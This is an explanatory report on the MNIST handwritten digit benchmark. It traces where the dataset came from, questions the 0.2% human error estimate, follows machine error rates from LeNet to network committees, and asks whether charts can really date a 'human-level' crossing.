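# MNIST and human-level error in handwritten digit recognition

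## What is MNIST, and where does its human error figure come from?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of single handwritten digits. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories assembled it in the mid-1990s from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered, and the name is short for "Modified NIST". Postal services and census offices wanted machines that could read handwritten numbers, and MNIST became the standard way to compare programs for this task. People often call it the first benchmark on which machines matched humans, usually citing a human error rate of 0.2%.

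Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a program receives 784 brightness values and must answer with one of the ten digits. Every image has a label, the recorded correct answer. The training set consists of 60,000 images, and a learning procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit their labels. The other 10,000 images form the test set, which the program should not see during training. Its test error is the share of these images that it labels wrongly:

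test error = number of wrong answers / 10,000

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an error of 0.2% means 20 wrong answers. With so few mistakes, chance can noticeably affect the measured error rate. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a study of how MNIST came about, uses a standard approximation in which an error rate *e* measured on *n* images has a 95% confidence interval of about *e* ± 2√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). On the MNIST test set, this is ±0.2 percentage points at an error of 1%, and roughly ±0.09 points at 0.2%.

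### The NIST competition

The Bell Laboratories group had outgrown two earlier collections of digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995) that the first held 1,200 digits from 12 friends of the researchers, and that programs soon read it with over 99% accuracy. The second came from zip codes on US mail and had 2,007 test digits. Software had cut the zip codes into single digits, sometimes in the wrong place, and about 2% of the test images had stray ink or lacked an essential stroke. Once error rates neared 3%, or 60 images, the group considered the test set too small to measure progress reliably.

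A larger supply of digits came from the Census Bureau, which wanted to know whether machines could read its forms. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports the results of a competition that the Bureau and NIST held in 1992. NIST sent out a training set taken from forms that 2,100 census field workers had filled in. The test set had 58,646 digits, written by 500 high school students as a short exercise in a mathematics or science class. Twenty-six organisations returned results from more than 45 systems. About half read over 95% of the test digits correctly, and the best had an error rate of 1.56%.

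According to LeCun and colleagues, many competitors did much worse on the test than they had expected, having reached error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training set. Patrick Grother of NIST examined the gap by running one classifier on every combination of the two sources, each time training it on digits from 450 writers and testing it on groups of 50 writers.

| Training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
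|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained on census workers' digits made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on the workers' own. When trained on the students' digits, it did about equally well on both. So the students' writing was more varied, and training on the census digits did not prepare the classifier for it.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer several explanations. The field workers who returned the form were probably more motivated than students who had to fill it in during class. The software that cut up the census forms failed more often, and may have discarded the hardest characters before they reached the training set. Some differences were in writing style, and Kodak reduced its error from 4.7% to 4.1% by adding sevens with a crossbar to its training data.

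The mismatch was a serious problem for the Bell Laboratories group because their methods adjusted the capacity of a classifier (roughly, its number of free parameters) to the amount and complexity of the training data. That adjustment makes sense only if the training and test digits come from the same distribution.

### How the group built MNIST

The group kept NIST's images but changed how they were split between training and test sets. NIST had scrambled the order of the students' digits but recorded who wrote each one, so the group could sort them by writer. Digits from the first 250 students went into the new training set and digits from the other 250 into the new test set, nearly 30,000 images in each. No student's handwriting appears in both sets, so memorising a particular student's handwriting doesn't help a program on the test. The group then brought each set up to 60,000 images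 with census workers' digits, starting at image 0 of the NIST training data for the training set and at image 35,000 for the test set.

The NIST originals are black-and-white images of 128 by 128 pixels. The group rescaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which turned the edges of the strokes grey. They then placed the digit in a field of 28 by 28 pixels, with its centre of mass at the centre. Yadav and Bottou, who matched the MNIST digits to their NIST originals, found a rounding error in this last step that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Programs that learn from correctly centred images therefore do substantially worse on the standard test set.

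The new test set had 60,000 images, but LeCun and colleagues ran their experiments on only the first 10,000 and never distributed the other 50,000. Yadav and Bottou, who reconstructed those 50,000 much later, think the group probably cut the set because 60,000 images were annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time.

The composition of those 10,000 images matters for any estimate of human error. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998), the usual reference for MNIST, reports 5,000 images from each source. Through their matching, Yadav and Bottou found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and 48 census employees wrote the other 4,999. The census images are much cleaner and add little to a program's total error.

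### The 0.2% estimate

The human error figure appears in the 1995 comparison by LeCun and colleagues. They report test errors of 0.7% and 0.9% for their two best programs and write that these can be compared to "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%". They describe no experiment and don't report how many people looked at digits, how many digits they saw or how long they had. Their chart of error rates has no entry for people.

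The 1998 paper gives no human error rate in its account of the database or of the results of LeNet-5, the laboratory's best-known digit-reading network. The nearest thing is a comment that covers only the 82 test images LeNet-5 got wrong. LeCun writes that some of them are truly ambiguous, but several are "perfectly identifiable by humans". He does not say how many images fall into each group.

Later researchers repeated the number, sometimes with a warning. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, puts human error at about 0.2% but adds that nobody has determined it for the whole test set. He also points out that some test digits can't be identified from the image alone, because a 4 can look exactly like a 9, or a 3 like a 5. Even a perfect reader would sometimes disagree with their labels.

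Keysers cites *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), by Simard, Le Cun and Denker, as the source of the 0.2%. That paper is older than MNIST and does not state the figure in its text. It has a bar chart of human and machine error rates on NIST digits, but the three researchers do not explain how they obtained the human rate. All three also worked on the 1995 comparison, so the 0.2% may well have the same source as the human error rate in that chart, though neither paper makes the connection.

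### Human error on postal digits

Simard, Le Cun and Denker do describe a human test on the other data in their paper, the 2,007 postal test digits, which they called extremely difficult. Two members of the group labelled the whole set by hand and got 2.5% wrong, or about 50 images. Scoring one person's labels against the other's, taken as the truth, also gave an error of 2.5%. The badly cut digits, about 2% of the images, could account for much of the human error.

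Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, credit the 2.5% figure to a proprietary 1991 AT&T report by Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger, but neither could provide a copy when asked. Chaaban and Scheessele therefore ran the test again with four undergraduates. Each student saw the 2,007 digits one at a time on a screen, in random order, over three sessions of about an hour, and had to click on an answer even when the digit was ambiguous. Three students each had an error rate of 2.34% and the fourth had 3.24%, for an average of 2.57%. Excluding four mislabeled digits lowered the average to 2.37%.

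Dong and colleagues had reported a lower figure, 1.51%, for the same digits. Their four subjects wrote answers on printed sheets of about 120 digits each. Chaaban and Scheessele object that a subject could compare a difficult digit with others on the page, and that someone had to read the handwritten answers to type them in. These objections are reasonable, but neither group tested whether either flaw changed the result. The 2.5% figure does have support from a second laboratory, but it applies to badly cut postal digits, none of which are in MNIST.

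### Human error on the students' digits

The 1992 competition produced a human error figure much closer to MNIST. One person classified the first 10,000 digits of the students' test set without seeing the correct answers, at about two characters per second, in sessions of one to two hours with long breaks between. Wilkinson and colleagues report an error of 1.57%, which later writers round to 1.5%. The best machine had an error of 1.56% on the full set, and they concluded that machines were approaching human performance on isolated digits.

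A second report that year, *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992), made the comparison look less favourable to the machines. The human reader was Jon Geist, one of the organisers. When a digit seemed ambiguous, he typed a question mark, which the scoring counted as an error. He did this for 1.22% of the images, or 122 digits. On the rest, his error rate was only 0.35%, or about 35 digits.

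Geist would have scored better if he had guessed at the 122 ambiguous images. Choosing at random among the ten digits would have brought his error down to 1.45%. Many of the images had only two plausible readings, and a coin toss between two readings for all 122 would have given 0.96%. Geist and Wilkinson add that a person who could pick the likelier reading would do better still. They also compared Geist with machines that could set aside the same share of doubtful digits. The best machine's error on the remaining digits was more than four times his.

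### What the measurements imply for MNIST

These numbers allow a rough estimate for the MNIST test set. Suppose that people misread 1.5% of the students' digits and none of the census workers' digits. Half of the test images come from students, so the overall human error is

0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.75%

or about 75 images, nearly four times the usual figure. The result depends heavily on how one treats Geist's question marks. The table repeats the calculation for four cases, still with no errors on the census half.

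| Treatment of the 122 ambiguous digits | Error on students' digits | Implied error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All count as errors | 1.57% | 0.79% |
| Random guess among ten digits | 1.45% | 0.73% |
| Random guess between two digits | 0.96% | 0.48% |
| Every guess correct | 0.35% | 0.17% |

To reach an overall error of 0.2%, a reader with Geist's record would have to guess right on about 117 of the 122 ambiguous digits, which is hard to believe at two characters per second. The 0.2% figure is not impossible, but it looks like the performance of a careful reader with plenty of time, while 0.75% looks like that of a fast reader who may decline to answer.

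The calculation is not conclusive because it applies one man's result to different images. Geist read NIST's originals, whereas a person tested on MNIST would see digits at a much lower resolution, which could hide a small gap or hook that distinguishes two digits. His 10,000 images also differed from the 5,001 student images in the MNIST test set, which come from only half of the student writers. Geist and Wilkinson thought it unlikely that his result would change much on the complete NIST test, but they had no second reader to show how much people differ. Among Chaaban and Scheessele's four students, the weakest made nearly 40% more errors than the others.

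The labels are also a source of doubt. To label its test characters correctly, NIST developed a system in which people classified them with help from a machine, which Wilkinson, Garris and Geist describe in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters For OCR Testing and Training*. A human "error" on an ambiguous digit can therefore be a disagreement between two human readers.

Time pressure probably raises the estimate, because a slower reader would avoid some of Geist's 35 outright mistakes. Assuming perfect reading of the census half lowers it by 0.05 percentage points for every 0.1% of actual error on those digits.

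## How did machine error fall from LeNet's results to about 0.2%?

Error fell because of networks designed for images, training sets enlarged with distorted digits, faster computers, and committees, which average the outputs of several networks. In the 1995 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, error rates varied widely between methods.

| Method | Free parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4,010 | 8.4% |
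| Nearest neighbour | none, but stores all 60,000 images | 2.4% |
| LeNet-1 | about 3,000 | 1.7% |
| Fully connected network | about 123,300 | 1.6% |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | about 60,000 | 0.9% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | three copies of LeNet-4 | 0.7% |

The linear classifier computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the largest sum. The nearest-neighbour method compares a new image with every training image and uses the labels of the three most similar ones to classify it. The fully connected network has a layer of 300 units between the pixels and the ten outputs, and each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the pixels.

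The group straightened slanted digits before testing these three methods, which lowered their errors. On digits left as written, LeCun later reported errors of 12% for the linear classifier, 5.0% for nearest neighbour and 4.7% for a fully connected network of the same size. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 reached about 1% without straightening, so their advantage was larger than the 1995 table shows.

### How LeNet-1 reads a digit

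LeNet-1 takes a 28-by-28-pixel image, with the digit shrunk to 16 by 16 and surrounded by blank pixels. It processes the image in five steps.

1. **Convolution.** Four filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights, slide across the image. A 5 by 5 filter fits into the image at 24 by 24 positions, so each filter produces a map of 24 by 24 values showing where its feature occurs.
2. **Subsampling.** The network averages each block of 2 by 2 values, which shrinks the four maps to 12 by 12.
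3. **Convolution.** A second set of 5 by 5 filters combines these simple features into more complex ones and produces twelve maps of 8 by 8.
4. **Subsampling.** Averaging shrinks the twelve maps to 4 by 4, or 192 values in all.
5. **Output.** Ten units, one per digit, each compute a weighted sum of the 192 values. The highest output is the answer.

In the first step, the value of a map at position (*i*, *j*) is

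y(i, j) = f(b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v))

where *x* is the image, *w* holds the 25 weights of the filter, *b* is a constant, and the sum runs over the 25 pixels under the filter. The function *f* squashes the result into a fixed range. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to design the filters by hand.

LeNet-1 has so few parameters because the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same at every position. Its first layer has 4 × 24 × 24 = 2,304 units but only 4 × 26 = 104 free parameters. If every unit had its own weights and constant, the layer would need 59,904. Most of the network's parameters are in the output step, which has 10 × 193 = 1,930. The total is about 3,000 according to the 1995 paper and about 2,600 according to the 1998 paper.

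Sharing weights makes sense for images because a feature that is useful in one place, such as the end of a stroke, is probably useful elsewhere too. A fully connected network would have to learn a separate detector for each position, which would take many more examples. Fewer free parameters also narrow the gap between training and test error.

Subsampling makes the network less sensitive to the exact positions of features. LeCun gives the example of a seven, which has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke at the bottom. Their rough arrangement identifies the digit even though their exact positions vary from writer to writer.

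The group had tuned LeNet-1 to its smaller collection of postal digits, and MNIST had enough images to train a larger network. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 kept the same alternating design but added more maps and fully connected units. LeNet-5 has six maps in its first convolutional layer and sixteen in its second, followed by layers of 120 and 84 units. These last two layers hold 58,284 of its 60,000 parameters.

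### Distorted training images

LeCun found that LeNet-5 improved as its training set grew from 15,000 to 60,000 images, which suggested that more data would help further. He had no more handwriting to use, so he made 540,000 extra images by randomly shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the originals, a technique known as augmentation. This lowered the test error from 0.95% to 0.8%, leaving 82 images misclassified. The gain is small relative to the statistical uncertainty, but he had not lengthened the training, so the network processed each image only about twice.

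Boosted LeNet-4, the best program of 1995, needed augmentation for a different reason. It is a committee of three networks that adds up their outputs. The first network trains in the usual way, the second trains on an equal mix of images that the first got right and wrong, and the third trains on images where the first two disagree. A network with an error of about 1% misreads only about 600 of 60,000 images, far too few to train the second network, so the group generated as many distorted digits as it needed.

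Neural networks then went out of fashion. By 2003 the virtual support vector machine, a different kind of classifier that also used distorted images, had reached 0.6% error. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) put neural networks back in the lead with a more realistic kind of distortion.

Shifting or slanting moves a whole digit in a uniform way. Simard and his co-authors wanted to imitate the small, uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, which bend different parts of a stroke differently. Their elastic distortion works as follows:

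- Give each pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
- Smooth these displacements with a Gaussian blur of width σ, so that neighbouring pixels move in similar directions.
- Multiply the displacements by a strength α.
- Work out each new pixel from the four old pixels around the displaced position, weighting the nearer ones more.

The digit becomes noise if σ is very small and shifts as a whole if σ is very large. The best results came from σ = 4 and α = 34. The table compares networks trained with the same error function. "Affine" means uniform changes such as shifts, rotations and slants.

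| Network | No distortion | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Elastic distortion cut the error by about a third or more for both the fully connected and the convolutional network. The convolutional network had the lower error under either kind of distortion, so its built-in structure still helped when the training data was augmented. Simard and colleagues note that computers had become about 30 times faster since the Bell Laboratories experiments, which allowed hundreds of passes through the training data, compared with 20 for LeNet-5.

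### Unsupervised pretraining

Another idea was to give the network a better starting point than the usual random weights. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) first trained a separate model on 5 by 5 patches of MNIST images, without using the labels. The model had to reconstruct each patch from a code of 50 numbers, most of them close to zero. This produced 50 filters, which they put into the first layer of a larger version of LeNet-5. They kept that layer fixed for ten passes and then trained the whole network as usual.

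Pretraining lowered the error from 0.70% to 0.60% on the original images, from 0.49% to 0.39% with elastic distortions, and from 1.01% to 0.89% with only 20,000 training images. Each gain amounted to about ten test images. The 0.39% beat the previous record of 0.40% by one image, a difference that Ranzato and colleagues say is not statistically significant.

### Large plain networks on graphics cards

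Four years later, a group at the Swiss institute IDSIA set the next record without convolution or pretraining. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes their fully connected networks, which had up to nine hidden layers. Researchers had generally considered such networks hard to train because the signal that corrects the weights shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan's group suspected that the networks might only need more training time.

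Graphics cards ran the training calculations about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, about 200 times as many parameters as LeNet-5, and took 114.5 hours to train. On an ordinary processor, the training would have taken about half a year.

A network of this size could easily memorise 60,000 images. To prevent that, the group applied new distortions to the entire training set before every pass, so the network rarely received the same image twice. They combined elastic distortion with rotation, scaling and slanting, but rotated 1s and 7s less than the other digits because the two look alike.

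The best network misclassified 35 test images, an error of 0.35%, and its second-ranked digit was correct for 30 of them. The smallest network, with 1.34 million weights, had an error of 0.49%. Size clearly helped, but depth alone was not enough, since the network with nine hidden layers had fewer weights than the best one and an error of 0.44%. Cireşan and colleagues call 0.35% significantly better than the previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%, but the difference is four or five images, well within the margin of roughly 12 images that the standard approximation gives at this error rate. The improvement over LeCun's 1998 result is more convincing. His fully connected network with 300 hidden units, trained on distorted digits, had an error of 3.6%.

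### Committees of networks

The same group next combined several networks into a committee by averaging their outputs. This helps when the networks make different mistakes, because the ones that are right can outweigh the one that is wrong. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports an error of 0.31% for a committee of fully connected networks. A committee of convolutional networks reached 0.27% the same year.

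Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) built the largest committee, with 35 networks, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They made six extra versions of MNIST by stretching or squeezing the digits to widths of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 pixels, then trained five networks on each of the seven versions, including the original.

Each network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 40 maps, followed by 150 fully connected units and ten outputs. It used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, instead of LeNet's averaging. If every filter in the second layer takes input from all 20 maps of the first, the network has about 76,000 parameters, not many more than LeNet-5. But it trained for around 800 passes on continually distorted digits, which took almost 14 hours even on a graphics card.

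The 35 networks had error rates from 0.29% to 0.59%, with an average of 0.44%. Averaging their outputs lowered the error to 0.23%, or 23 misclassified images. Cireşan and colleagues described this as the first time an artificial method had come close to the human error rate of about 0.2%.

Their other tests help explain the improvement. Five networks trained on the original images had an average error of 0.47%, and combining them gave 0.46%, almost no gain, presumably because they mostly failed on the same digits. Combining five networks at each of the other widths gave lower errors, between 0.26% and 0.37%, and mixing the widths reduced the error further. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error of 0.52%, so the extra images alone do not account for the result. Adding five more widths, for a total of 60 networks, gave 0.24%, so adding widths no longer helped.

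### DropConnect

*Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) reported the final drop, to 0.21%. DropConnect sets a random subset of the weights in a fully connected layer to zero at each training step to stop the network from memorising its training images.

An ordinary layer computes

r = a(Wv)

where *v* is the list of inputs, *W* is the table of weights, and *a* is an activation function applied to each unit's sum. One common choice is the rectified linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with DropConnect computes

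r = a((M * W)v)

The mask *M* has the same shape as *W*, and each of its entries is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The star means that each weight is multiplied by its own mask entry. Wan's group used *p* = 0.5 and drew a new mask for every training image, so each image affected only the weights that its mask kept.

Dropout, an earlier method from Geoffrey Hinton's group, masks whole units instead:

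r = m * a(Wv)

In Dropout, *m* has only one random entry for each unit. For example, a unit with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 has a full sum of 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.3, so its rectified output under Dropout is either 1.3 or 0. DropConnect can remove any combination of the three terms, so the sum can take eight values, including 1.7 when only the middle weight is missing.

At test time the network should give one stable answer, ideally the average over all possible masks. A layer with *k* weights has 2^k masks, far too many to try, so dropout averages the sums first and then applies the activation function. In the example, the average sum is 0.65, so this approximation gives 0.65, while the true average of the eight rectified outputs is 0.70.

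Wan's group used a closer approximation. Each unit's sum *u* adds up many independent random terms, so it roughly follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with

mean = pWv

variance = p(1 − p)(W * W)(v * v)

The program draws 1,000 values from this distribution, applies the activation function to each, and averages the results. For the example unit, the mean is 0.65 and the variance is 0.46. The average output is about 0.71, which is close to the true value even with only three inputs.

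### How much of the 0.21% is due to DropConnect?

Wan's group first tested fully connected networks without augmentation. With the rectified linear function, the average error was 1.28% with Dropout, 1.20% with DropConnect and 1.62% with neither. Each method had the lower error with one of the two other activation functions they tried.

For the record attempt they used a convolutional network with 32 and 64 maps and applied the masks to a layer of 150 units. They trained five networks for each setting. The table gives the five networks' average error and the error after averaging their outputs, which the paper calls voting.

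| Augmentation | Mask | Single network (average) | Five-network vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.77% | 0.67% |
| None | Dropout | 0.59% | 0.52% |
| None | DropConnect | 0.63% | 0.57% |
| Random crops | None | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| Random crops | Dropout | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Random crops | DropConnect | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| Crops, rotation and scaling | None | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| Crops, rotation and scaling | Dropout | 0.28% | 0.27% |
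| Crops, rotation and scaling | DropConnect | 0.28% | 0.21% |

With full augmentation and voting, the networks without any mask also reached 0.21%. A single unmasked network without augmentation had an error rate of 0.77%. Augmentation removed 47 errors, voting removed another 9, and adding DropConnect to both removed no more.

DropConnect helped more when there was less augmentation. It lowered the average error of single networks by 0.14 percentage points on the original images and by 0.11 points with random crops, but by only 0.02 points with full augmentation, which is less than the variation among the five networks. This is not surprising, since DropConnect and augmentation both reduce memorisation. In the final vote, the error was 0.21% with DropConnect and 0.27% with Dropout. That difference is six images in a single trial of each and could easily be chance.

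Wan and colleagues presented the 0.21% error rate as a result of their approach, DropConnect, and the record became associated with that name. *A snapshot of image pre-processing for convolutional neural networks* (Tabik, Peralta and colleagues, 2017) still listed DropConnect as the state of the art on MNIST. The record is more accurately described as the result of five convolutional networks with heavy augmentation.

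The main results, with the number of test images each method got wrong, are:

| Year | Method | Test error | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Boosted LeNet-4 | 0.7% | about 70 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, elastic distortions | 0.4% | about 40 |
| 2006 | Convolutional network, pretrained first layer | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | Large fully connected network | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2011 | Committee of fully connected networks | 0.31% | 31 |
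| 2011 | Committee of convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 |
| 2013 | Five convolutional networks, with or without DropConnect | 0.21% | 21 |

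## Was handwriting recognition the first capability to reach human level?

The best-known evidence that MNIST came first is a chart of benchmark scores by Douwe Kiela and colleagues. On this chart, MNIST scores came close to human level in 2012, before scores for photographs and speech did. In the data now in use, however, MNIST scores did not pass human level until 2018, after the other two had.

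### The chart and its versions

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the chart in *Dynabench* to support their argument that AI systems were exhausting fixed benchmarks, whose questions never change, at an increasing rate. They wrote that systems used to take decades to pass an estimate of human performance and now routinely took a few years. One example was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that its makers had judged beyond the methods of the day, but that systems saturated within a year. The paper's remedy was Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to fool the current best systems.

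MNIST is one of the older benchmarks on the chart, where progress toward human level was slow compared with the newer ones. Kiela and colleagues did not argue that handwriting recognition was the first capability to reach human level, and they warned that "super-human" scores depend on narrow definitions of human performance.

By 2023 Kiela considered the chart "hopelessly outdated". He and three co-authors published a new version, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of Contextual AI, a company that sells language-model products to businesses. The new version kept the old lines and added newer language benchmarks.

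Many readers know the chart from Our World in Data, which redrew it as *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). The site replaced the benchmark names with names of abilities. MNIST became "Handwriting recognition", the photograph collection ImageNet became "Image recognition", and Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, became "Speech recognition". The dataset still has the title of the 2021 paper, but the numbers come from the 2023 blog post.

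### How the chart places a score

Contextual AI gives this formula for the position of a score:

position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The formula sets it to −1 and the human score to 0, and Our World in Data multiplies both by 100. The scores must be accuracies, because with error rates the starting score would become +1.

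For MNIST, the best baseline in LeCun's 1998 paper is boosted LeNet-4, with an error of 0.7% and so an accuracy of 99.3%. The usual human estimate corresponds to an accuracy of 99.8%. The committee with an error of 0.23% therefore has the position

(99.77 − 99.8) / |99.3 − 99.8| = −0.03 / 0.5 = −0.06

or −6 on Our World in Data's scale. The table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Year | Test error | Position |
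|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.7% | −100 |
| 2003 | 0.4% | −40 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | −38 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | −30 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | −6 |
| 2013 | 0.21% | −2 |
| 2018 | 0.18% | +4 |

The distance from −100 to 0 is half a percentage point, or 50 test images, so each image moves the line by two points.

Contextual AI does not list the values behind each line, so the 0.7% start and the 0.2% human error are inferences. The chart's metadata, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), supports them because it contains the sequence 1998, 2002, 2003, 2006, 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2018, which closely matches the history of MNIST records. The line was also still below zero at 0.21% and above it at 0.18%, which implies a human error between those two values.

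A different starting value stretches or compresses the line, but only a different human figure can change the year in which it crosses zero. With a start of 0.8%, for example, the 2013 result would be at about −1.7 and the 2018 result at about +3.3.

### When each line crossed zero

Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, a graphic based on Contextual AI's data, gives the year in which AI matched human performance on each benchmark.

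| Ability | Benchmark | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ImageNet | 2015 |
| Speech recognition | Switchboard | 2017 |
| Handwriting recognition | MNIST | 2018 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD | 2018 |
| Language understanding | GLUE | 2020 |
| Common-sense completion | HellaSwag | 2023 |

The 2018 result for MNIST is almost certainly from *RMDL* (2018), or "random multimodel deep learning". The method trains a committee of networks of three types, chooses the number and size of their layers at random, and takes a majority vote. With 15 networks its error was 0.21%, the same as the 2013 record. *Image Classification on MNIST*, a copy of the leaderboard from the website Papers with Code, lists an error of 0.18% for 30 networks, dated May 2018. No earlier dated entry is below 0.23%, and Kiela and his co-authors used Papers with Code to find results. The 2018 crossing therefore depends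 on three fewer misclassified images than the 2013 record, a gain that came from doubling the number of networks.

The ImageNet date also depends on which humans are used for comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares machines with two groups of people on a task that allows five guesses per photograph. The better of two trained annotators had an error of 5.1%, and a network by Kaiming He and colleagues reached 4.49% in 2015. But that annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so the 5.1% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the annotator and the network. AI Impacts also gave the task to five untrained people, whose median error was 19%. By that standard, machines passed humans in 2012, when the network AlexNet had an error of 15.3%.

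AlexNet was still far behind the trained annotator. Taking the best ImageNet result of 2010, an error of 28.2%, as the starting score, AlexNet's position in 2012 was about −44, compared with −6 for MNIST, so MNIST was ahead by this measure.

Kiela's group has described the MNIST timeline in several ways. *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI's announcement of the platform, says that human-level performance took "about 18 years" on MNIST, about six on ImageNet and about one on GLUE, without giving the start or end years. Eighteen years from 1998 is 2016, when the best new result on the leaderboard was an error rate of 0.25%. Eighteen years from the 1995 comparison is 2013, which fits if an error rate of 0.21% counts as human level. The chart's data give 20 years, from 1998 to 2018. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper from the same project, says only that MNIST took several years to saturate.

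### Can the test set show a crossing?

The difference between error rates of 0.21% and 0.2% is one image in 10,000, and the MNIST test set is far too small to measure it. If a program makes 21 errors on 10,000 images, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 13 to 32 errors per 10,000. The interval is slightly lopsided because an error count can't fall below zero. The table gives exact 95% intervals for other results.

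| Wrong images | Year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2012 | 15 to 35 |
| 21 | 2013 | 13 to 32 |
| 18 | 2018 | 11 to 28 |
| 13 | 2020 | 7 to 22 |

The last row is the best result on the Papers with Code leaderboard. Every interval includes 20 errors, so none of these programs is measurably better or worse than a person with an error rate of exactly 0.2%. A program would have to make 11 errors or fewer to be measurably better.

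This calculation treats an estimated human error rate as exact. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), by Max Roser, explains that a line above zero means the AI system scored more points than "the humans who did the same test", but there is no record of humans taking the same MNIST test as the AI systems.

The date when machines reached human level shifts by decades depending on which human error rate is used. The table uses the conventional 0.2% and three of the values implied by the human reader's results in the 1992 NIST test.

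| Assumed human error | First result at or below it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | Boosted LeNet-4, 0.7% | 1995 |
| 0.48% | Convolutional network with elastic distortions, 0.4% | 2003 |
| 0.2% | RMDL, 0.18% | 2018 |
| 0.17% | Two networks, 0.17% and 0.13% | 2020 |

If human error is 0.75%, machines reached human level in the paper that first reported MNIST results. The chart's formula is then no longer useful. The starting score would already be better than the human score, so it would be at +100 instead of −100. The gap between those two scores would be only 0.05 percentage points, so the 2013 result would be at +1,080.

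### Earlier candidates outside the chart

The chart covers only some benchmarks and no games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so MNIST can be first only among recognition tests. Even among those there are earlier candidates, such as the 1992 NIST competition, in which the best machine matched the human reader if his question marks count as errors.

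Traffic sign recognition is a better-documented candidate. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a contest that held its final at a neural network conference in 2011. Programs had to sort 12,630 test photographs of road signs into 43 classes, and the organisers tested people on the same photographs.

The organisers ran two human experiments. In one, 32 people each classified random batches of 400 images, together covering the test set exactly once. Each person saw the original photograph, an enlarged copy and a copy with stronger contrast, then clicked on the matching sign. In the other, eight people classified the same 500 practice images, and the one with the best score then classified the entire test set over several sessions.

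| Reader | Correct | Error | Wrong images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 0.54% | 68 |
| Best individual | 99.22% | 0.78% | 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 1.16% | 147 |
| Next-best program | 98.31% | 1.69% | 213 |

The winning committee came from IDSIA, the group behind the 0.23% result on MNIST. Cireşan and colleagues reported both results in the same paper in February 2012 and said that people made twice as many errors as their program on the traffic signs. That ratio is for the average person, and it falls to about 1.4 for the best individual. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, the official leaderboard, lists only the average as human performance.

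Stallkamp and colleagues could compare the committee with the best individual using McNemar's test because both had classified the same images. The test uses only the images that one classified correctly and the other did not. The committee was significantly better (p = 0.014), meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Running the same test on MNIST would require a person's answers to its images.

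The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because McNemar's test assumes that results on different images are independent. The photographs come from video taken while driving, with 30 images of each physical sign, so the test set shows only 421 different signs. Results on images of the same sign tend to be alike. One overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors.

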